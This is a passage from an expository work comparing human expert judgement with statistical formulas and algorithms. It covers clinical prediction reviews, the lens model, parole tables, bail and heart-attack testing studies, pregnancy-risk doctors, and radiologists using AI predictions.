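On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate in the first review and 13% more accurate in the second. Grove and his colleagues counted a win only if the difference reached 0.1 on a common scale. Grove and Meehl illustrate this threshold with hit rates of 60% and 50%, or correlations of 0.57 and 0.50. The share of clear wins for the formula ranged from 33% to 47%, depending on the analysis.

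The reviewers had hoped to find areas where clinicians excelled, but the eight studies in which clinicians beat the formula had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attribute these results to chance and to the extra information that clinicians often had. More training and experience made little or no difference to how clinicians compared with the formula. We would expect this under the experience model if clinicians seldom learned the outcomes of their cases, but we would also expect it if their main problem was inconsistency, which practice may not fix.

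### How noise lowers a forecaster's score

The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates inconsistency from lack of knowledge. It compares two weighted sums of the same recorded cues. One is the sum that best predicts the outcome, and the other is the sum that best reproduces a person's forecasts. The correlation between the person's forecasts and the outcomes is then

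*r* = *G*·*R*ₑ·*R*ₛ + *C*·√(1 − *R*ₑ²)·√(1 − *R*ₛ²).

- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the person's forecasts and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It measures how consistently the person uses the cues.
- *G* is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the person gives the cues roughly the right relative weights.
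- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave out. It is positive if the person knows something about the outcome that no weighted sum of the cues captures.

The equation has only two terms because the remainder left by a best-fitting weighted sum of the cues is uncorrelated with every cue. Neither sum can therefore correlate with either remainder, so the only possible correlations are between the two sums and between the two remainders.

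If *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ are both 0.7, *G* is 0.9 and *C* is 0, the person's forecasts have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.44 with the outcomes. Replacing the person with the weighted sum that best reproduces their forecasts raises the correlation to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. This "model of the judge" uses no new information about the world, but it applies the person's own weights in the same way every time, so *R*ₛ rises to 1.

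If *C* is 0.2, the person has some insight that the model lacks. The second term adds 0.2 × 0.51, or about 0.10, so the person's score rises to 0.54.

| Source of the forecast | *C* = 0 | *C* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| A consistent model of the person | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| The best weighted sum of the cues | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The best weighted sum plus the person's insight | 0.70 | 0.71 |

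The person would need a *C* of about 0.37 to match the model. In the last row, the insight adds 0.10 for the person alone but only 0.01 for someone who already has the best formula.

With *C* at 0, the person falls short of the best formula by 0.26. Wrong weights account for 0.07 and inconsistency for 0.19. The person in this example has quite good intuition about which cues matter but still predicts badly. However, a low *R*ₛ doesn't prove that someone is inconsistent, because they might be consistently following a complicated but useless rule. To tell the two apart, researchers have to show people the same case twice.

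### Models of the judge and equal weights

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested models of the judge in 1970, using data from 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The psychologists' assessments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' diagnoses, and the models of their judgement averaged 0.31. The best weighted sum of the scores reached 0.46. Replacing the psychologists with consistent models of their own judgement gained only 0.03, while correcting the weights gained another 0.15. If the models missed some of the psychologists' insight, the first gain understates how much noise hurt their accuracy, but their larger problem on this task seems to have been that they didn't know how much each score mattered. This result fits the theory of weak intuition better than the worked example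 does.

Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, found that choosing the right weights may matter less than one would expect. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979), he compared ways of predicting how professors would later rate graduate students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated at 0.19 with the professors' ratings, and a model of the committee reached 0.25. A regression reached 0.38 on students it had not been fitted to, and a formula that gave every cue the same weight reached 0.48.

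Equal weights work because cues usually overlap. Suppose two cues on the same scale have a correlation of 0.5, and one is three times as important as the other. A formula that counts them equally still has a correlation of 0.96 with the ideal formula. Even if the cues were unrelated, the two formulas would have a correlation of 0.89. A regression on a small sample can easily do worse, because chance patterns in the data distort its weights. Burgess's tally benefited from the same effect. In a 1931 study of 1,192 Minnesota parolees, weighted and unweighted scores had a correlation of 0.92.

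Equal weighting still requires someone to choose relevant cues and to know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. In the larger of the two reviews, formulas with fitted weights generally did better than equally weighted ones.

This division of labour helps explain why people with deep knowledge of a field often forecast poorly, a puzzle that Camerer and Johnson (1991) pose in *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*. They begin with an imaginary fatal disease and a costly drug that keeps victims alive. Specialists who are looking for a cure must also predict which patients' lives the drug would extend the longest. A specialist may understand very well how the disease works and still not know how much weight to give each symptom when forecasting survival. Their knowledge helps them choose and observe the cues, as experts did for Burgess's and Wittman's formulas. Meehl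 compared the remaining step, combining the cues, to a supermarket checkout, where nobody estimates the total by looking at the heap of shopping.

### Why scoring by averages favours the formula

Recht argues that we should expect the formulas to win, because Meehl's conditions almost guarantee it. Under those conditions, two people with identical records must receive the same forecast, so we can sort everyone into groups with identical records and ask which forecast would have been best for each group. For squared error, the argument has three steps.

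1. Let *q* be the share of a group for whom the event happened, and let *p* be the forecast for everyone in the group. The squared error is (1 − *p*)² for a share *q* of the group and *p*² for the rest, so the group's average error is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².
2. This simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). As with a forecast for one person, the error is smallest when the forecast equals the true rate, *q*.
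3. The overall score is the average of the groups' errors, weighted by their size. The best set of forecasts therefore gives every group its own rate.

So the best possible forecast is a statistic. Nobody knows the rates for future cases, but past rates are a good guess as long as the future resembles the past. The argument also works for other ways of scoring. If only accuracy counts, for example, the best answer for each group is its more common outcome. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of score determines the best procedure.

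In 1942, the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to judging individuals by averages. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, he argued, a particular delinquent does not have an 80% chance of doing so. He is certain either to offend again or not to, for reasons in his own life. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five. The odds obviously matter to him, even though he will play only once. Their reply shows why a person should care about probabilities, but it doesn't settle what a good decision is. Recht points out that doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out, and that the people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average.

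### What the argument leaves to explain

Recht's proof sets a limit on how well anyone can predict from a given record, but it doesn't show how close a particular formula or person comes to that limit. A clinician who had learned the right rates would tie with the formula, as clinicians did in 38% to 47% of the comparisons. The proof also covers tasks such as telling dogs from cats in photographs. In 1954 an ideal rule for that task existed in principle, but nobody could find it, so people did better than formulas.

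We can extend the algebra to cover the other explanations. Suppose a forecaster may give different forecasts to people with identical records. The expected squared error for the group is then

*q*(1 − *q*) + *b*² + *v* − 2*c*.

Here *b* is the gap between the forecaster's average forecast and the true rate, *v* is the variance of the forecasts within the group, and *c* is the covariance between forecasts and outcomes. *c* is positive if the forecaster tends to give higher forecasts to the people for whom the event will happen. Poor intuition contributes to *b*, noise to *v*, and useful private information to *c*. For a statistical rule, *v* and *c* are zero, but *b* can be nonzero if the rule learned from too few cases or the rate has changed.

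Suppose 30% of men with a certain record will offend again, so *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.21. A psychiatrist with no private information makes forecasts for these men that average 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The psychiatrist's expected squared error is 0.21 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.26, where 0.01 is the squared bias and 0.04 is the variance of the forecasts. A rule that uses the rate among 100 similar men from the past has an expected squared error of about 0.212. If the rate came from only three such men, the rule's error would be 0.28, which is higher than the psychiatrist's.

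Recht's argument therefore explains why a rule with plenty of good data hardly ever loses under Meehl's conditions, without assuming that people's intuition is weak. We still need to explain people's errors to understand why the rule wins easily on some tasks and only ties on others. Noise can cause some of these errors, and Goldberg's results suggest that others occur because people don't know the right weights.

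Any explanation must also account for why the same people do well elsewhere. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) contrasts the clinical studies with research in which simple rules of thumb work very well under everyday conditions. One of its three possible explanations is that something about clinical work makes people's normal abilities ineffective. Clinical work may well lack the valid cues and quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein give as conditions for reliable intuition.

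### The broken leg

Meehl illustrated private information with a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday, he has a broken leg. An actuarial table that doesn't record broken legs still gives a 90% chance that he'll go, but anyone who has seen him would put it near zero.

Meehl accepted that clinicians may notice such things, but he wanted to count how often they were right when they claimed an exception. If someone lowers the forecast from 0.9 to 0 for a real broken leg, the squared error falls by 0.81. If they do the same for a false hunch on an ordinary Friday, the expected squared error rises by 0.81. Overruling the table therefore reduces the error on average only if more than half of the supposed exceptions are real. This is why Meehl ended his book by warning that "always the actuary will have the final word".

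In most of the 136 studies, clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and the formula never had more than they did. In a study of 162 students entering the University of Minnesota in 1939, a formula predicted grades using only high school rank and an aptitude score. Counsellors also had other test results, an eight-page form about each student's life and an interview. For women, the counsellors' predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual grades, and the formula's had a correlation of 0.70. For men, the correlations were 0.35 for the counsellors and 0.45 for the formula.

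In some studies, extra information made people less accurate. *The Holistic Judgment Conceit* reports that Ægisdóttir and colleagues found this among clinicians. It also describes an experiment in which 132 people responsible for hiring picked the better performer from pairs of airline ticketing agents. Those who saw an unstructured interview rating as well as test scores were more confident but less accurate, because they gave too much weight to the interview. In the error formula, the interview increased *b* and *v* by more than it increased *c*.

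Knowing the prisoners personally did not help much either. In 1934, Ferris Laune, an actuary in the Illinois prisons, asked several inmates for their hunches about how 150 fellow prisoners would do on parole. By 1950, researchers could check 110 of these cases. Schuessler reports that the hunches did slightly worse than Burgess's method, and that neither did much better than predicting the same outcome for everyone.

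These findings suggest that people who know more than a formula will beat it only if their extra knowledge predicts the outcome and they give it the right weight. But most of the studies compared averages over all cases, which can hide the few times people had good reason to depart from the formula among the many times they didn't. Detecting those few requires a test for information the algorithm lacks, such as comparing people whose records look identical to the algorithm.

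A formula can also use what clinicians notice if someone records it. Once the table has a column for "broken leg", the formula adjusts the professor's forecast automatically. This works for common exceptions, but a formula can't learn how much weight to give something that has happened only once.

### Rules that go stale

Recht warns that a rule can lose accuracy when the population changes faster than anyone updates the rule. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, but medical risk scores may stay the same for decades, even though they can become ineffective within years.

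The Illinois parole system had an early problem with outdated prediction tables. It introduced Burgess's method in 1933 and a new table in 1938, based on 9,000 parolees from earlier years. When a researcher compared this table with the records of 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, men at every level of risk had broken parole less often than predicted, by about 13% on average. A later study of 8,013 parolees confirmed that the table was out of date. Schuessler blames major social changes that had made it easier or harder to succeed on parole.

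An outdated rule may still predict better than a person. If the true rate for a group has moved by 13 percentage points, the rule's expected squared error rises by about 0.017, whereas bias and noise added 0.05 to the psychiatrist's in the earlier example. The rule may also still rank people correctly if all the rates fall together, but ranking can fail too. In a study of federal prisoners, a table built from men released up to June 1934 showed risk rising steadily from one score to the next, but the pattern was erratic among men released in the following six months.

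Clinicians can have the same problem, since their experience also comes from past cases. They have an advantage only if they notice that conditions have changed and adjust by roughly the right amount. Recht worries that people who routinely defer to rules may lose the expertise they would need to do this.

The criminologist Lloyd Ohlin found a mechanical way to keep Illinois's parole prediction table up to date. Parole there lasted five years, and the number of men who violated it in the first year had a stable relationship to the total over all five, so he could adjust the table every year without waiting for the full results. The revised tables predicted overall violation rates reasonably well, but that didn't guarantee they would predict individual outcomes any better than the overall rate did.

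## Doctors testing for heart attacks and judges setting bail

The Illinois parole tables covered only men whom officials had chosen to release, so they did not show how the men kept in prison would have behaved if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, argue that early comparisons of experts with formulas largely ignored this problem, which makes it hard to judge how robust the results are. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan worked on their study, which concerns bail in New York City, and on a later one about emergency doctors. Both studies compare professionals with an algorithm on hundreds of thousands of cases, and both had to account for missing outcomes.

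### Outcomes that nobody records

Suppose a judge sees six defendants with identical records. She releases four and jails the other two because something in their manner makes her think they will flee.

| Defendant | Judge's decision | Recorded outcome | Would miss court if free (hunches right) | Would miss court if free (hunches wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release | Came to court | No | No |
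| B | Release | Came to court | No | No |
| C | Release | Came to court | No | No |
| D | Release | Missed court | Yes | Yes |
| E | Jail | None | Yes | No |
| F | Jail | None | Yes | No |
| Share missing court | | 1 in 4 | 3 in 6 | 1 in 6 |

An algorithm trained on the records would learn that one in four such defendants misses court. If the judge's hunches were right, the true rate is one in two, and releasing E and F would lead to two more missed court dates. A researcher who filled in the gaps with the recorded rate would expect only 0.5 more. If the hunches were wrong, the true rate is one in six, and the judge jailed two people who would have come to court. The records are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't show whether the hunches were right.

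The gaps matter only when a policy would release people whom the judge jailed, because we then have to guess what those people would have done. We don't have to guess to know that if the judge had jailed D as well, there would have been one fewer missed court date.

### Bail in New York

Under New York law, judges deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. Kleinberg and colleagues obtained data on 758,027 such defendants from 2008 to 2013. They trained an algorithm on the released defendants in one part of the data and tested it on another part. The algorithm adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. It predicts the chance of a missed court date from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including past failures to appear. The well-known figures for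 reduced crime in New York refer to missed court dates, because the results use "crime" as shorthand for them.

The algorithm's AUC was only 0.71, but it found many defendants whom judges treated as much safer than they were. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, compared with 15.2% of all released defendants.

Judges might have known about the risk and released these people anyway because they thought jail was too harsh. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict judges with lenient ones. Cases went to whichever judge was working that day, so both kinds of judge saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter group had ranked defendants as the algorithm did, all its extra jailings would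 have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of them did.

Differences in leniency also let us work around the missing outcomes. The records include outcomes for everyone the lenient judges released, so we can simulate jailing more of these people, starting with those at highest predicted risk. At the stricter judges' jailing rate, this reduces missed court dates by 20.1%, while the stricter judges themselves reduced them by only 9.9%. The algorithm could have matched that 9.9% reduction by jailing 2.8 percentage points more defendants than the lenient judges did, instead of 6.6.

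This comparison would be unfair if lenient judges were unusually good at noticing unrecorded signs of risk. In that case, the defendants they released would be safer than defendants with the same records whom other judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues found no such difference.

The best-known results come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the algorithm ranks all defendants and replaces every decision.

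| | Judges | Algorithm, same jailing rate | Algorithm, same rate of missed court dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants jailed | 26.4% | 26.4% | 15.4% |
| Missed court dates, as a share of all defendants | 11.3% | 8.5% | 11.3% |

The algorithm could cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by about 42% without more missed court dates. It would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how often those people would have missed court, using similar defendants whom judges had released. They also calculated a worst case by assuming that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. The algorithm would then still cut missed court dates by about 14%, or jailing by about 19%. Most of the gain came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and the researchers already knew whether those people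 had missed court.

The results were similar for 151,461 people charged with serious crimes in 40 large American counties. There, the algorithm predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. Using its predictions could reduce the rate of these outcomes by 18.8% while releasing the same share of defendants, or reduce jailing by 24.5% while keeping that rate the same. A simpler method, ordinary regression, also outperformed the New York judges, although the machine-learning algorithm's gain was 25% larger.

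Part of the judges' problem seems to have been inconsistency. In a modern version of Goldberg's models of the judge, Kleinberg and colleagues trained another algorithm to predict whom judges would jail, without data on who later missed court. In the comparison between the two most lenient groups of judges, following these predictions would have cut missed court dates by 13.4%, against 9.9% for the judges and 20.1% for the algorithm that predicted risk. Models of individual judges also did better than the judges themselves, so the gain did not come only from averaging many people's views. Judges were most consistent about low-risk defendants and least consistent about high-risk ones.

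But not all of these departures from the usual pattern are necessarily noise. If a judge makes an exception and releases a father so that he can keep his job, the decision will look like a mistake in a study that counts only missed court dates.

### Whom doctors test for a heart attack

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large, top-ranked hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors there had to decide which patients to test for a newly blocked artery in the heart. The definitive test, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries and injects dye, carries a risk of stroke and kidney failure. Doctors can start with a stress test, which makes the heart work harder, but this delays treatment if the artery is blocked.

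The doctors ordered one or both tests after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients then received treatment, usually a stent (a metal tube that holds the artery open) and occasionally bypass surgery. The algorithm predicted whether testing a patient would lead to such treatment within ten days, using 16,405 variables available when the patient arrived, such as earlier diagnoses, past laboratory results and the main symptom. This target depends partly on doctors' judgement, because a cardiologist decides whom to treat. But if cardiologists treat too many people, tests will seem more useful than they are, so overtreatment can't explain why so many tests turned out to be useless.

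The table divides the tested patients into five equal groups by predicted risk. The last column applies the same risk limits to all patients.

| Predicted risk | Tests that led to treatment | Cost per year of life gained | Patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1% | $1,352,000 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $319,000 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,000 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,000 | 8.8% |
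| Highest | 42.9% | $46,000 | 38.3% |

On average, testing cost about $90,000 per year of life gained, which is below the common limit of $150,000. But much of the testing was wasteful, because 62% of the tests exceeded that limit.

Doctors also left most patients in the highest-risk group untested, so those patients' test results are missing, just as the outcomes for E and F were. The doctors had useful information about these patients that the algorithm lacked. If the algorithm's predictions for the untested high-risk patients had been right, testing them would have found about ten times as many blockages as the doctors' tests did, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider implausible. When they added ECG traces to the model for the patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients, including all the highest-risk untested ones.

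Instead of guessing the untested patients' test results, the researchers counted their deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart damage within 30 days. This was possible because a patient whose blockage goes unnoticed can still suffer the harm that treatment might have prevented, whereas a jailed defendant can't miss court. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the chance of such an event is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients, but 15.6% in the riskiest of ten groups and 6.8% in the next. The riskiest group contained fewer than a hundred visits, so its exact rate is uncertain. The four riskiest groups together made up 6.9% of the untested, and all had rates above the 2% threshold.

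Differences between shifts gave more direct evidence. Testing was more common when some triage teams, who assess patients on arrival, were on shift than when others were. Extra testing had no detectable effect on patients' health overall. But among the highest-risk patients, those who arrived on the shifts with the most testing were about a third less likely to die within a year, a difference of about 2.5 percentage points.

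This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. Patients on different shifts were similar on most recorded measures, but not all. Among patients with very low predicted risk, those who came on high-testing shifts had slightly more deaths after the first month. Needless tests may have harmed them, or they may have been sicker in ways the records missed. The comparison also cannot show whether testing would help patients whom no shift would have tested. The estimate of how many more patients doctors should test therefore ranges from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number they already test.

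Mullainathan and Obermeyer found the same two errors in 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. About 53% of the tests were poor value, and for every 100 patients tested, at least 18 others wrongly went untested. These records contained no ECGs or laboratory results, so the researchers could not check the doctors' reasons as closely.

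### The cues that doctors used

To find out how many variables doctors relied on, Mullainathan and Obermeyer fitted risk models that allowed different numbers of variables. On new patients, the model with 224 variables best predicted test results, but the model with only 49 best predicted whom doctors had tested. When the variables in the smaller model raised a patient's predicted risk from 5% to 10%, doctors were about 7 percentage points more likely to order a test. When the increase came from variables that only the larger model included, doctors were no more likely to order one, although those variables also predicted the results.

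The doctors' intuition gave most of the 49 cues roughly the right weight but missed others, much as Kahneman and Klein would expect. The neglected cues had small individual effects that added up to a large one. About 74% of the high-risk patients whom doctors failed to test were among the 20% of patients whose risk the smaller model understated most.

Dawes and Meehl argued that formulas beat people because they are simpler, but this algorithm did better because it was more complex. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that modern methods can fit complicated patterns that older ones could not. Both findings are compatible with the experience model, since a formula needs many cases before extra complexity helps it.

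Chest pain was the clearest exception to how well the doctors weighted information. It does raise the risk of a blockage, but patients who complained of it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others with the same predicted risk. Doctors generally gave too much weight to symptoms, and slightly too much to age and sex, and neglected past laboratory results and vital signs such as blood pressure.

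Doctors gave too much weight mainly to symptoms typical of a heart attack, meaning those more common in patients with a blockage than in other patients. Suppose 2% of patients have a blockage, and chest pain is five times as common among them as among everyone else. The odds of a blockage in a patient with chest pain are then 5 to 49, a probability of about 9%. A doctor who is also swayed by how typical the symptom is will in effect count the factor of five again. If she counts it fully both times, she will put the odds at 25 to 49, a probability of about 34%.

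This evidence about the doctors' thinking is only suggestive, because the 49 cues cover only what was recorded, and a doctor may also consider a patient's colour, breathing and way of speaking. More experienced doctors tested fewer people and matched their tests to risk more closely, whereas experience had made little difference in the large reviews of clinical prediction. Emergency doctors may get more useful feedback than the clinicians in those reviews, or the doctors who stay in emergency medicine may have been better from the start.

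### Aims other than the predicted outcome

An algorithm that does better on one outcome may do worse on others that matter to the person it would replace. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. They chose bail because the law limits what judges should consider when setting it. They would not draw the same conclusion about sentencing, where judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse.

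New York judges may have cared more about violence than about missed court dates. An algorithm trained only on missed court dates would still have reduced arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3% at the same release rate. One trained on those crimes would have reduced the arrests by 57.3%. Judges may also have wanted to avoid racial disparities. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of the people whom judges jailed and 90.1% of those whom the algorithm would jail. When the researchers kept the algorithm from jailing more Black or more Hispanic defendants than the judges did, it lost almost none of its advantage.

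Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on defendants' jobs or families, so they turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received bail guidelines based on predicted risk, and their decisions moved towards the guidelines. The researchers argue that judges who were already achieving their aims would have had no reason to change.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, offers another possible reason. When an algorithm recommended leniency, judges made lenient bail decisions 50% more often in borderline cases. This fits the idea that a recommendation protects a judge's reputation if a released defendant later commits a violent crime. If so, judges may follow a tool because it makes mistakes less damaging to their reputations, even if they had estimated the risk correctly themselves.

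Doctors may have financial reasons to order tests. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model, a doctor tests when her estimate of the risk exceeds some threshold. Payment for each test lowers the threshold, which can explain why doctors test low-risk patients but not why they leave high-risk ones untested. Wrong estimates of risk can explain both. Rewarding doctors for testing less could therefore do harm, because they might also test fewer high-risk patients. On the shifts with the least testing, doctors tested fewer low-risk patients, but they also tested only 5.8% of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3% on the shifts with the most testing.

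Doctors seem to have overlooked the risk for many of the high-risk untested patients, rather than recognising it and judging them too frail for treatment. These patients had an average age of 58.5, close to the 57.8 of tested patients, whereas patients with recorded reasons against treatment averaged 68.5. A doctor who suspected a blockage would also normally order at least an ECG and a troponin test, even for a frail patient. Yet among the high-risk untested patients, 4.3% of those without an ECG and 6.6% of those without a troponin test had a serious event within 30 days, both well above the 2% threshold.

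### Comparing an algorithm with one doctor at a time

Doctors also differ in how readily they flag patients, which can make an average misleading. Suppose an algorithm's sensitivity is always the square root of its false-alarm rate. One cautious doctor catches 60% of the real cases and wrongly flags 36% of the others. A more relaxed colleague catches 20% and wrongly flags 4%. Each does exactly as well as the algorithm would at the same false-alarm rate. Their average is a sensitivity of 40% with 20% false alarms. At that rate the algorithm would catch 45%, so it appears to beat the doctors as a group although it beats neither of them individually.

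*Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared an algorithm with individual doctors, using data from free health check-ups in China for couples planning to conceive. Doctors classified each couple's pregnancy risk, and the records later showed whether the birth was normal. Among 1,137,010 couples with sufficiently complete records, 5.4% had an abnormal outcome. The doctors had flagged 28.4% of the couples with an abnormal outcome and 23.8% of the couples whose babies were born normally, so their warnings were only slightly better than chance.

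The researchers focused on 584 doctors who had each assessed more than 300 couples. One doctor's skill is hard to measure even with that many couples, because a doctor who assessed 400 would see only about 22 abnormal births. A measured sensitivity of 28% would then have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

To allow for this, Feng and colleagues worked out a range of error rates that fitted each doctor's results. They replaced the doctor only if a single setting of the algorithm would have both higher sensitivity and fewer false alarms than every pair of rates in that range. This test would replace 175 doctors, or 30.0%. Their preferred test, which is less strict, starts with a rough assumption about the doctor's error rates, updates it with the doctor's results, and requires a 95% probability that one setting of the algorithm is better on both measures. It would replace 46.1%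 of the doctors.

The other doctors weren't necessarily better than the algorithm, since some had too few cases for a clear result. On cases the researchers had set aside, the preferred combination of the algorithm and the remaining doctors raised sensitivity by 46.6%, from about 23% to 33%. It also reduced the false-alarm rate by 10.1%, from about 21% to 19%.

The result fits the theory's explanation for weak intuition, because these doctors typically didn't know how earlier pregnancies had ended when they assessed new couples. The algorithm was not very accurate, with an AUC of 0.69, but it was trained on 233,435 cases with known outcomes. It would replace 51.2% of the doctors who had worked only in township clinics and 39.8% of those who had worked only in county hospitals.

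The method assumes that each doctor applies the same threshold to every patient. Feng and colleagues show that without this assumption, even someone who knows every risk exactly can seem to perform badly. A bank, for example, may reject a large loan and accept a small one with the same chance of default, because it would lose more on the large one. They found no strong evidence that more cautious doctors saw riskier patients, but that doesn't show whether each doctor applied the same threshold to all her patients.

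A doctor's warning may also change the outcome, making good doctors look worse than they are. If a couple follows her advice and has a healthy baby, her warning counts as a false alarm. If they decide not to conceive, they don't appear in the data.

### A trial with real judges

The New York simulation assumes that judges follow every recommendation, but in practice they often override the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) points out that an override may use information the algorithm lacks or bring back the judge's own mistakes.

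A randomised trial can test the combination of judge and algorithm, and it also solves part of the problem of missing outcomes. Suppose a trial randomly splits 2,000 defendants into two equal groups, and judges see risk scores for only one group. About the same number in each group would miss court if everyone were released without cash bail. If 90 people released without cash bail miss court in the group with scores, and 110 do in the other group, the judges with scores must have imposed cash bail on about 20 more people who would have missed court without it. We can calculate this without knowing who those people were, as long as the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

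*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2025) analysed such a trial of an existing risk score. The score did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judges with the score or a large language model would have made the decisions less accurate.

These results count against any general claim that algorithms decide bail better than judges, but they don't refute the New York study, which tested a different algorithm. The quality of the tool may explain much of the difference. New York judges already received a recommendation based on a six-item checklist, which predicted missed court dates only modestly well. Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm outperformed judges who had that help. The algorithm was trained on several hundred thousand local cases, while a general language model may have little information about how defendants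 in a particular court behave.

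## Radiologists and software that reads scans

The bail trial showed that professionals may decide no better after seeing a prediction, but not how they use it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and other scans. Radiology is a demanding test of the theory because it depends on perception, where people outperformed formulas for decades. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said it was time to stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years.

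The experiment involved 227 radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's hospitals. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, so the task resembled their ordinary work. Participants used a slider to give the probability of each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, which are cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

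Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray and an AI's predictions, with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, and with all three. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image, so radiologists who saw the history had information that the AI did not.

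Most of the radiologists (159) assessed each patient once, with a different set of 15 patients under each condition. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The other 35 assessed 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it. In the last two groups, the researchers could compare each radiologist's answers about the same patient with and without the AI.

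Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist only for some patients. The researchers therefore asked five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, to read every X-ray with the patient's history. They counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. The standard was expert opinion, as in Choi and colleagues' ECG study, and here the panel also saw the history while the AI did not. But the results were similar when the researchers kept only the cases on which the panel was clearly decided.

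### What the predictions and the history added

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Combining a radiologist's answers with the AI's in the best possible way would have raised the AUC to 0.88, so the radiologists' answers contained useful information that the AI's did not.

When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their own probabilities closer to the AI's, shrinking the average gap by 18.3%. But their answers came no closer to the panel's on average, and they took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, brought their answers 4.0% closer to the panel's, although part of that gain may be because the panel had read the same history.

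The AI had almost no effect on average because gains in some cases cancelled losses in others. Radiologists did better when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and worse when its prediction was uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but it worsened the performance of those who had been confident that the patient didn't have the condition.

The researchers' measure of distance from the panel's answer may exaggerate the harm. They used the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which, unlike squared error, rewards overconfidence. If the true chance is 0.3, stating 0.3 gives an expected difference of 0.42, while stating 0 gives 0.30. A radiologist who sensibly became less certain after an ambiguous prediction could therefore score worse. But radiologists also made more wrong decisions about follow-up when the AI was uncertain,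 so the measure can't be the whole explanation.

### Two mistakes in combining predictions

In Cunningham's model, people know how reliable another agent's answer is, so consulting that agent can't make them less accurate on average. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner of this kind, who would combine a radiologist's own reading with the software's prediction in three steps.

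1. Start with the odds of the condition based on everything except the AI. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 20% means odds of 1/4.
2. Work out how much more likely the AI would be to make this prediction if the condition were present than if it were absent, among patients who otherwise look the same to the radiologist. This figure is the likelihood ratio.
3. Multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio.

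To describe how real radiologists depart from this, the researchers used the formula

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(own odds).

For an ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* both equal 1. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own reading.

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability at 50%, and the AI supplies entirely new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/10. Her estimate should fall to about 9%. With a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 1, it falls only to 35%, so she has moved in the right direction but by too little. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person who makes only this mistake is still better off with the AI, because whenever the advice changes her decision, the ideal reasoner would have made the same change.

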